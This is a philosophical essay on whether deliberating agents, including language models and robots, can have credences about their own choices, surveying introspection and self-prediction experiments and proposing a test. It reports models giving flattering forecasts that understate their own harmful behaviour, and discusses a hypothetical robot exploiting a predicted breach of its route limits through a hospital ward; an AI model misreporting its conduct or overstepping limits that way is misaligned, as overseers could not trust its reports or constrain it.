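Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that a self-prediction advantage shows special access, because similar models should predict one another well and a model is most similar to itself. A fair test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random initialization, rather than with GPT-4o.

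"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reports tests of 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without extra training. For each item, the researchers measured which of two words a model gave the higher probability as a continuation, then asked it which word was the better continuation. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should fit them better than they fit those of a very similar model. The stated preferences showed no such advantage, whether the text was ordinary prose, grammatical nonsense or a string of random words. Pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave the same result, and for these the correlation between stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The similarity between two models helped to predict how well one's stated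 preferences fit the other's probabilities, but being the same model added nothing.

However, asking a model "which word is better?" is different from asking it "which would you write?", because the model could answer the first question using only what it has learned about English. Binder's questions were at least about the model.

Binder's team also ran an experiment that partly compares a model with a twin. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The old version is about as close to a twin as a model can have. On prompts where the two versions behaved differently, the new version's forecasts matched its own behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old version's 21.7%, though the team had not trained it to forecast the new behaviour. Still, the same weights produce both answers and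 forecasts, so training that changes the answers may also change the forecasts without any self-inspection.

The dispute matters less for act credences than for claims about introspection, because the evidence for a credence can be public. A driver, for example, may learn from her friends that she brakes late. If a model that was still deciding estimated its own choice from what similar models choose, the estimate would still be an act credence, which the strong version of Levi's thesis forbids.

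### Forecasting a decision that takes reasoning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tried to isolate a model's knowledge of its own policy (the π of the title). They chose open-ended tasks on which different models gave very different answers, so that knowing the usual answer would not help. In one task, the model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, such as the third. Overall, without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The comparison did not control for similarity, so the objection from twins applies here too.

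Their test with ethical dilemmas comes closer to deliberation. They generated 750 dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. A model gave its probabilities of taking each option once immediately and once after written reasoning. In a third prompt, they told the model that it was about to reason through the dilemma and asked it to predict what its "future self" would conclude, without solving the dilemma yet. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were.

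The prompt puts the forecast just before the decision, but the forecasts and the reasoned answers came from separate runs, so the model reasoned without access to its forecast. No run ended in a choice. Even the reasoned answers were pairs of probabilities, so the model was predicting what probabilities it would later give for its own actions.

Naphade and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When the model was asked for a forecast, one layer of the network spread its attention over more of the text. When they copied this attention pattern into the run where the model answered immediately, it reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two runs. They conjecture that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model forecasts its considered decision by considering the dilemma more carefully, which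 again fits transparency better than self-observation.

### Self-description against outside prediction

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how often they tend to do something, rather than how they would answer a particular prompt. They measured these rates for twelve models on nine evaluations. In one, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the models to forecast the rates and calculated the correlation between forecast and behaviour, where 1 means the forecasts track the differences between situations perfectly and 0 means they don't track them at all.

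| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the questions | 0.35 |
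| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts about themselves mostly described how AI assistants behave in general. They fitted the forecaster's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not do detectably better than smaller models, though the data could not exclude a small improvement. On some of the evaluations, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was model-specific behaviour that the forecasts could have captured.

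The word "you" only made the predictions more favourable. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Models also predicted higher test scores for themselves than for other agents. Flattery can explain both findings. Someone sympathetic to Levi might instead read the 0% as a resolution, like that of Vavova's would-be marathon runner, who says she will train in spite of her record. That reading doesn't explain the test scores, because a prediction about how much chemistry one knows is not a resolution. Joyce's defence of self-fulfilling beliefs doesn't justify the models' denials of harmful behaviour either, because their behaviour did not match those denials.

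Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models, each on records of its own tendency to agree with statements. The forecasts improved, but the training also changed the tendency. Afterwards, Llama's forecasts correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour and at 0.74 with the old behaviour it was trained on. Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts correlated at 0.85 with its new behaviour and at 0.95 with its old behaviour. How accurate a forecast looks can therefore depend on whether it is compared with the model's behaviour before or after training.

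They also repeated Binder's training. Llama's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen3 model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, but the correlations for forecasts of rates barely changed (0.18 to 0.19 for Llama). They suggest that a network's answer to one prompt is already present in its activity as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect a report to it, whereas a rate over hundreds of prompts is not present in any single pass.

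Other work offers stronger evidence that models can report their own dispositions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to apply randomly generated weights to the features of a decision. The models could report these weights accurately, even though nobody could have guessed them from the questions.

Joyce allows a diner who is choosing a wine to ignore her past choices, which are evidence of how often she picks red. Most language models use this kind of evidence badly even when they have nothing to decide. So if a model fails to predict its own choice midway through a decision, deliberation may not be the cause.

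### Stating a probability and sampling at one

These results don't show whether a model can state the probabilities from which its next word is drawn. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained several small models to answer questions about their own internal workings. One question asked what probability the model had assigned to the word that followed a given word in the conversation. The training program computed the correct answer in the same pass through the network, so the answer stayed up to date as the weights changed.

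When asked what probability it had assigned to a word earlier in the conversation, an 8-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right whole percentage 36.5% of the time, against 26.3% for a table that always supplied the most frequent answer. It did better on questions about how spread out its predictions had been, scoring 50.8% against 21.8%. Training can therefore give a model some access to its own action probabilities. But the questions concerned words already in the conversation, some of them written by the user, so the answers were reports of past probabilities, not act credences.

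Predicting how often a language model will take a given action requires knowing its temperature as well as its word probabilities. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Their judgements were no more accurate than chance or than other models' judgements of the same sentences.

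None of these experiments runs the reverse test, in which researchers would tell a model to turn left with probability 0.7 and then count how often it did. The closest is *BehaviorBench* (2026), which concerns human choices. It compares two ways of getting a distribution of human answers from a model, which can either state the whole distribution at once or answer as one person many times over. Most general-purpose models were closer to the human data when they stated the distribution. Models specialised in human behaviour tended to be closer when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the distribution.

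A model can thus describe a distribution well but sample from it badly. If this also holds for its own choices, a model that sincerely adopts the plan "left with probability 0.7" might turn left nine times in ten. Like the forgetful driver after someone has tampered with her randomising device, it should then expect to turn left with probability 0.9, even though it decided on 0.7.

### Self-modelling and introspection

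In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) proposes reserving the word "introspection" for a model's access to its current internal states. Knowing facts of the form "in situation X, I would do Y" is self-modelling, which Binder's experiments measure. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes, without that dependence running through the model's own written output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it.

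An act credence belongs with self-modelling because its content, such as "I will turn left", is about an action and not a state of the network. Having one doesn't require introspection in Lindsey's sense, and even a model that introspects very well could lack one.

Lindsey's best-known experiment therefore bears on the thesis only indirectly. It adds a pattern of activity associated with some concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal state, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues question what the model notices. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its internal state. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, so they may detect only that something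 is unusual. (Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.)

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether a model can tell what it meant to say. The experimenter asks the model for the first word that comes to mind, but writes its reply for it, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. The model normally calls the word an accident. If the experimenter injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model more often accepts the word as its own. Injecting the concept after the reply has no such effect. So the model seems to check the word against a state it was in before the word appeared.

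It is unclear whether that state was an expectation or an intention. Lindsey remarks that the two coincide here, because the program samples from the model's predictions for its own character. A person who says "that was an accident" treats the mismatch as a mistake in what they did, which is characteristic of an intention. But the question put to the model included those words, so its answer can't show which state it was.

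### Forecasts made while the choice is open

Levi's thesis allows a model to forecast its behaviour on a hypothetical prompt, in another conversation or on average over hundreds of cases, and it does not apply to words the model has already written. Testing the thesis requires asking a model what it will do while it is still deciding and its reasoning can still change the result.

The forecast can influence the behaviour it predicts, because it becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Texts in which someone says "I'll probably go left" tend to continue with a left turn, so the model may treat its forecast as a decision already made and go left, just as a model that has guessed "Maxwell" continues as if it knew the author. Or it may do the opposite of what it forecast, like Askell's Bob. Blandfort and Pawar state that their method assumes that asking a model about its behaviour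 does not influence the behaviour, and they note that survey researchers call such an influence in people the mere-measurement effect.

Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can foresee its own behaviour. A model that writes "90% left" and then turns left nine times in ten may have foreseen its choices, or it may have followed the prediction it had already written.

### A test with hidden, shown and false forecasts

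An experimenter can separate these possibilities because a language model, unlike a person, can be stopped partway through its reasoning and copied. Suppose a model is reasoning in writing about whether to go left or right. The experimenter stops it partway, saves the conversation, and continues it from that point 400 times. If 60% of these runs end in a left turn, a good forecast should match that figure, which has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

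Two checks are needed first. If all 400 runs end the same way, the choice was already settled by the stopping point, so that point is useless for the test. Adding a strong reason to go right, such as a blocked door on the left, should also lower the 60% figure for going left. If it doesn't, the runs differ only because of random sampling, and the model isn't deliberating.

The experimenter then treats groups of copies differently:

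- **Hidden forecast.** Some copies state how likely they are to go left. The experimenter notes the figure and discards them, and the copies that go on to choose never see it.
- **Shown forecast.** The copies that choose find the forecast in their own reasoning.
- **False forecast.** They find "90%" there instead, in the same words.

The experiment needs several controls. Some copies of the model should read that an outside observer puts the chance of a left turn at 90%, and others should read the figure 90% in an unrelated statement, to check whether the model is merely influenced by numbers. To meet Song's objection, a very similar model should forecast the choice from the same text. The model should also forecast such choices before it begins to deliberate, because if its forecasts were already poor, the experiment can't show that deliberation made them worse. Experimenters should not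 train the model on its scores, because that would reward it for becoming predictable.

Another manipulation separates evidence about what the model will do from reasons to choose a corridor. Some copies receive the information that the model went left in 80% of earlier runs, which helps predict its choice but doesn't help show which corridor is better. Others receive information about the blocked door, which helps with both.

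| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are good before deliberation, fail during it and recover after the decision | Levi's strong thesis, as a description of this model |
| Hidden forecasts change with the blocked door but ignore the record | Transparency: the model forecasts by deciding |
| Hidden forecasts match the 60% and respond to the record, while the choice ignores the record | Rabinowicz and Hájek: act credences exist during deliberation, though perhaps idle ones |
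| The false 90% pulls the choice towards left, and the observer's 90% does not | Joyce: the model's belief about its decision helps to make itself true |
| Any 90% pulls the choice towards left | None, since the model is following the text |
| The choice stays at 60% after the false 90%, and the model corrects the figure when asked again | Rabinowicz and Hájek, more strongly |

The fourth result would not by itself establish Joyce's view. A model that reads "I'll go left, 90%" in its own reasoning may treat it as a half-formed intention, and Levi doesn't object to those. To distinguish an intention from a prediction, the experimenter could give some copies of the model the false forecast worded as a plan ("I'm inclined to go left") and give others the forecast worded as a statistic ("given my record, I'll probably go left"). Joyce's account requires the second wording to have an effect too,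 provided that the model accepts the figure.

Levi can also reply to the third result that a copy that stops to state a forecast has stopped deliberating, and that it is a spectator because the choice it forecasts belongs to other copies. The last result is harder for him to answer because the copy that rejects the false figure can go straight on to choose, although it still had to interrupt its deliberation to answer the question.

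A less direct question avoids the interruption. Suppose the model's task includes guessing which way another copy went at the same junction yesterday. One group of copies estimates the probability that the other copy went left supposing they go left themselves, a second group estimates it supposing they go right, and a third estimates it without supposing either. If the answers are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.62, then by the formula that extends Spohn's ban from acts to events, the copies give their own left turn a probability of (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.6. Nobody has asked them to forecast their own act, and no prize depends on it.

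The model might have based its 0.62 on a general idea of what AI systems do, as Blandfort and Pawar's models seem to have done. The experimenter can check by stopping the reasoning at different points and comparing the model's guess about yesterday's copy with its own leaning. If the two rise and fall together, even though yesterday's copy did not share today's unfinished reasoning, the model is using its own likely choice as a premise while it is still deciding, as the man in Damascus does.

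The same set-up can test the weak thesis, which holds that a deliberating agent must regard every option as a serious possibility. The experimenter would tell the model that a predictor with a perfect record expects it to go left, continue only with copies that say they are certain they will go left, and then mention the blocked door. If those copies take the blocked door into account and turn right, their decision still depended on the reasons, like Hieronymi's decision to adopt. Levi would answer that they were never certain, and the experimenter would need some evidence of their certainty beyond their own reports.

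## Whether the predicting part belongs to the agent that decides

When one copy of a language model forecasts a choice that another copy makes, Levi can reply that the forecasting copy is only a spectator. He can say the same about a network that forecasts what a steering program in the same robot will do. Whether the reply is fair depends on what counts as part of the agent.

Liu and Price consider a man whose phone assistant, Siri, predicts what he will do and assigns a probability even to the act he is deciding on. The man and the phone together therefore have act credences. Liu and Price argue that the man alone does not, because Siri bears no responsibility for what he decides, and that this would still be true if Siri were inside his skull instead of on his phone.

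### Two ways to answer "what will I do?"

The argument rests on the transparency claim, which Liu and Price take from Richard Moran. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) separates theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. A person answers the theoretical question "What was I about to do?" by discovering an intention she already had, but she answers the deliberative question "What am I going to do now?" by making a decision. Similarly, someone asked whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. For Moran, this explains why people can say what they think without gathering evidence about themselves, and why their word carries special weight.

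Liu and Price illustrate the difference with an example set in a bed and breakfast. The owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes to toast today, she can charge him for it even if he doesn't eat it, but if he says he expects to order toast tomorrow and then doesn't, he was only mistaken. After his predictions have been wrong for a week, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. It is hard to hear the second question as separate from the first.

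There are three practical explanations for this. Deciding may take the attention the guest would need for forecasting. The forecast may be pointless, since he will know the answer as soon as he decides. Or it may change too much while he makes up his mind to be worth having. Liu and Price regard all three as empirical matters. They think transparency supplies a categorical reason, because for someone deciding about toast, "do you expect to order it?" is the same question as "will you have it?"

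### The practical reasons in a machine with parallel parts

A robot with two processors can choose on one and forecast on the other, so the attention problem disappears.

A forecast of a decision is not pointless if it arrives before the decision and other parts of the system can use it in the meantime. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, uses such forecasts. A small model predicts the next few tokens that a large model would write, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, which takes less time than writing the tokens one by one. Suppose the only possible words are "left" and "right", and the small model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 while the large model gives it 0.7. If the small model proposes "left", the program accepts it with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and otherwise writes "right". If the small model proposes "right", the program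 always accepts it. "Left" therefore appears with probability 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 0.7, as it would if the large model wrote alone.

A changing forecast can be useful too. Suppose a network monitors the robot as it compares two corridors. The network puts the chance of a left turn at 0.6, and a second later its estimate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Those average 0.6, as the Reflection principle requires, so 0.6 is the right figure to act on until then.

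A forecast is more troublesome when it changes the choice. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers someone wondering whether to get up who judges that she will probably stay in bed. If she takes this as a reason to get up, she becomes less likely to stay in bed, which weakens the reason. White concludes that the prediction can't sensibly count for or against staying in bed.

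But if she accepts that and leaves the prediction out of her reasoning, then reading it does not alter her choice, and it remains as accurate as it was. Spohn's claim that act credences are irrelevant to the choice therefore helps to make them possible. The instability mainly affects agents who do treat a forecast as a reason, like Bob in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*

A suitably built machine can avoid all the practical obstacles, so the case against its having act credences comes down to transparency.

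### How categorical transparency is

Moran's own account is weaker than the word "categorical" suggests. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) calls transparency an achievement rather than a law of logic. A person achieves it only to the extent that her reasons determine her attitudes, and he describes this capacity as "partial, fragile, and imperfect". People can also look at themselves as a spectator would, and sometimes they should. Someone who can't make rational sense of a fear of hers may still take what Moran calls external responsibility for it, by managing it.

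Liu and Price quote his remark that a person cannot treat her own thoughts as mere data "all the way down". This rules out a person who only ever predicts herself, but not someone who makes decisions and also has predictions about them.

Transparency does seem to rule out substituting a prediction for a decision. White describes a friend who has come into a large sum of money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting. His prediction may well be accurate, but he is at fault for offering it when he should be making up his mind.

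On this reading, the thesis is a rule about how to answer a practical question. A machine that answers by comparing its options does not break the rule if it also forecasts what it will do.

### The test of authority

Liu and Price also use an analogy with tennis to decide what belongs to the agent. When a player challenges a line call, there is no verdict until Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system, gives its ruling. A spectator can ask Siri whether the ball was out, but Siri's answer is not part of the umpiring. An airport arrivals board, by contrast, only has to give information, so if a second screen showed the flight times while the board's flaps turned, one could reasonably call the pair an arrivals board. An umpiring system needs a single final authority. Siri could become part of one if its ruling made Hawk-Eye's unnecessary, but not by predicting what Hawk-Eye will rule.

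We could apply a similar test to warehouse robots. Suppose the warehouse's traffic program accepts forecasts and reservations. A forecast, such as "0.8 that I turn left", helps other robots plan. A reservation closes the left corridor to other robots, and a robot that reserves it and then turns right has broken a commitment. The part of the robot that can make reservations has authority over the turn, while a part that can only send forecasts has none, no matter how accurate it is or how much the other parts rely on it.

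None of the philosophers in this dispute applies the thesis to robots built in these ways, so the verdicts attributed to them on the next three designs are inferred from what they say about people.

### A forecast the chooser never reads

The simplest design is the robot with the sealed forecast, where one program both compares the corridors and steers. This robot is like the man with the phone if he never looked at it. Liu and Price would say that the agent is the choosing program and that it has no act credence, and Levi would agree. If someone insisted that the agent was the whole robot, Levi could still appeal to his claim that act credences are useless, because the sealed number doesn't affect anything the robot does.

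Joyce could accept the forecast as a belief, but not as the kind he thinks deliberation needs, because the network fits the forecast to the robot's record and nothing about a sealed forecast helps make it true. Liu and Price point out that the man and his phone, taken as one agent, formally violate Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy, because Siri proportions its forecasts to the earlier evidence.

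Hájek's remarks don't commit him to counting the sealed network's forecast as the robot's credence, though he could most easily do so, since he accepts unnoticed credences and the credences of groups. Suppose a company's analysts put the chance that its board will approve a merger at 80%, then lock the figure in a drawer. It would be odd to say that the company is 80% confident of approving the merger, and the network's forecast is like the analysts' figure.

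### A forecast the chooser consults

If the choosing program reads the network's forecast while it is still comparing corridors, it can still overrule the network, so Liu and Price would treat the network as an adviser. But the forecast has then reached the part that decides, which has to respond to it in some way.

Hájek has a direct answer. He borrows the idea of an expert, a source whose probabilities an agent adopts when it learns them:

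P(X | the expert gives X a probability of p) = p

Suppose the choosing program treats the network as an expert about its turns, as many people treat a weather forecaster as an expert about rain. If the program reads from the network a probability of 0.8 for turning left, its own credence in turning left should be 0.8. Under the strong thesis, it should have no credence at all about whether it will turn left.

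Liu and Price could reply that the network stops being an expert when deliberation starts, because the program can overturn any forecast. White similarly argues that if you regard a choice as up to you, you must also regard it as up to you whether to overturn a prediction of it, so the prediction doesn't constrain what you may reasonably decide. White treats whether it bears on what you may reasonably expect as a further and more controversial question. Suppose the program has read a forecast of 0.8 for a left turn a thousand times, could have overruled it every time, and turned left 800 times. When it reads 0.8 again, it has as good a reason as any onlooker to expect a left turn.

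Levi can accept this, as long as the program doesn't use the credence to calculate the value of its options. But that condition makes the program ignore useful evidence when the forecast bears on something that matters, as it did for the man in Damascus. Joyce would let the program use the forecast as evidence of that kind or set it aside, but would not let it turn left merely because it is likely to.

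### One network that forecasts and chooses

When a language model controls a robot, the same weights produce the sentence "I'll probably go left" and the command that turns the robot. An engineer can't separate a predicting part from a deciding part, but the two outputs still differ in their authority over the robot, because only the command moves its wheels.

Liu and Price discuss a similar arrangement in a footnote about tennis. Siri could be in the same box as Hawk-Eye and still not be part of the umpiring system, if it had no authority. If it did have authority, it would belong to a combined system that, like Hawk-Eye alone, had no verdict until it finished. Liu and Price could treat the network's forecast in the same way. If the forecast has no authority over the turn, it is an observer's opinion, even though it is produced on the agent's hardware. A forecast with some authority is a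 decision in progress, and they already accept credences that an agent reaches by tentative deliberation.

That reply is too convenient because it would work for any forecast in any system, so no machine could be a counterexample. It also doesn't account for forecasts that have more than one basis. A network might assign a left turn a probability of 0.7 partly because the left corridor looks slightly better, and partly because it has usually gone left when the corridors looked this close. Its record raises the probability without making the left corridor look any better. If the same network then chooses the turn, it is an agent with a forecast based partly on evidence about itself, and the test of authority gives no reason to attribute that forecast to a different agent.

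Hájek would count this forecast as an act credence. Joyce's model accounts for the part of the forecast that depends on the merits of the corridors, and he would allow the network to ignore its record but would not require it to. Levi would say that the forecast does not help the network choose between the corridors. Liu and Price would have to say that, to the extent that the network draws on its record, it is not deliberating, and only the categorical version of transparency supports that claim.

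### Whether the boundary protects the thesis by definition

An opponent may suspect that Liu and Price have made the thesis true by definition, since they place whatever predicts the choice outside the agent. They partly concede this by allowing that the man and his phone can be called an "extended agent", to which the thesis does not apply. They can still say that authority identifies the agent independently of what does the predicting. In the warehouse, for example, an engineer can find out which part makes reservations without knowing where the forecasts come from.

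Whether a part is responsible for the decision is a less reliable guide to whether it belongs to the agent. The diner's memory of ordering red on nine evenings plays no part in what she orders tonight, but it is still her memory. If a memory can be hers without playing a part in her decision, it is unclear why an expectation can't.

The difficulty is plainer for organisations, and Hájek finds the thesis especially implausible for them. Suppose a board will vote on Friday on whether to build a factory. The planning department is 80% confident of approval, so it orders steel on Wednesday. The company is responsible for both the vote and the order. If the agent is whatever bears responsibility, the company is the agent, and it has acted on a credence about a choice it is still considering. Liu and Price could answer that only the board is responsible for the vote, but customers and creditors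 would hold the company responsible.

### Better evidence, and learning who the agent is

Hájek also thinks the thesis gets the difference between agents and onlookers backwards. An onlooker may have a credence about which wine the diner will order, but the diner typically has the same evidence and more, such as a slight inclination towards red that nobody else can detect. "You get to make the news," Hájek writes, and you know it before everyone else. It would be strange if the person with the best evidence were the only one who could not have a credence.

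Liu and Price reply that deliberation gives the diner a different way to know what she will do. She can know by deciding, but while she is deciding she can't rely on the evidence an onlooker would use. The first claim is plausible, but the thesis has to establish the second, and that restriction isn't easy to find in a machine. An engineer can connect the forecasting network to the choosing program's internal state, so that the network can detect leanings no outsider can see, and deliberation does not break the connection.

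But machines also give reason to doubt Hájek's premise, because an agent with access to the evidence may not use it well. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, language models that saw their own records predicted their own behavior less accurately than other models did from the same records.

In Hájek's other argument, which is about identity, you know a lot about an agent's options, desires and habits, and you have a credence about what they will choose. Then you discover that the agent is you. According to the thesis, your credence should now disappear, which seems odd.

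In another version, you know that you are one of two agents but not which one. A warehouse program might be in this position. Suppose it is equally likely to be controlling robot A or robot B, and the logs give A a 0.8 chance of turning left and B a 0.4 chance. Its credence that it will turn left itself should then be

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

The program could avoid having this credence about its own act only by giving up its credences about the robots, including one it doesn't control.

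Liu and Price answer that learning that you are the agent does change your situation, because you can now settle the question by deciding. They think the beliefs you formed as an onlooker lapse while you deliberate. If they are right, the program can't assume, as the calculation does, that A's chance of turning left is still 0.8 given that the program controls A. But that assumption is reasonable if the logs come from occasions when A's program knew which robot it was controlling, because the logs would then already reflect any difference that deciding in the first person makes.

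### Vavova's version of the thesis

Vavova accepts that Hájek's attacks are formidable but thinks he has missed the most plausible version of the thesis, which she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. In this version, the thesis matters for acts that are hard to carry through, such as training for a marathon, and not for easy ones like choosing a wine. Hájek objects that onlookers can predict a choice without denying that it is free, so the agent should be able to as well. Vavova replies that a bookmaker who takes bets on the marathon does disregard the runner's freedom, but harmlessly, because he isn't the one deciding what to do.

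Since she still allows the runner a credence, Vavova calls her view "deliberation complicates prediction". She sketches two ways to work it out.

On one view, an agent may be less confident of failing than the statistics suggest, because statistics don't constrain free choices the way they constrain lotteries. Unless the extra confidence improved its behaviour, a machine that did this would make bad forecasts, as Blandfort and Pawar's models did about their own harmful behaviour.

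The agent may instead keep the same estimate but treat the evidence for it as weaker. Seven left turns in ten and 70 in 100 both give an estimate of 0.7. One more left turn raises the estimate to 8/11, or 0.73, for the short record, but only to 71/101, or 0.70, for the long one. While deciding, an agent could treat a long record as if it were a short one, so that new information changed its forecast more. An engineer could build a self-model that did this, and the agent would have an act credence throughout. It would comply with Vavova's version of the thesis but not with Levi's strong thesis.

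### Whether machines take responsibility

The owner of the bed and breakfast can charge a guest for toast the guest ordered, but if a robot breaks a commitment, its operator pays. If responsibility means liability or blame, present machines probably don't have it. They would then not be agents in Liu and Price's sense, so they couldn't be evidence for or against the thesis.

Moran's account requires less, since he tries to assume only that people can act for reasons and ask for reasons. A person who answers a deliberative question assumes that her assessment of the reasons will determine her attitude. An engineer can check for something similar in a machine by using the blocked-door test, which shows whether a change in the reasons changes the choice. A planning program that always carries out the result of its comparison passes this test more reliably than most people would. Language models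 pass it unevenly, since their written reasoning changes their answers to some questions but not to others.

White suggests a more demanding standard, which concerns how an agent uses forecasts of its own faults. Someone who expects to say something cruel if she phones her mother may have good reason not to call. White counts this as responsible self-management, but he argues that people must not exploit the wrongs they expect to commit. Suppose a delivery robot predicts that when its battery runs low, it will take a short cut through a hospital ward it is supposed to avoid. It could recharge early to prevent this, or it could accept extra deliveries, counting on the time the short cut will save. A planner that only maximises deliveries would accept the extra work, because it treats its later conduct as one more fact about the route. A robot that recharged because the short cut would be wrong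 would take a kind of responsibility for its later conduct, which it could do only by predicting that conduct.
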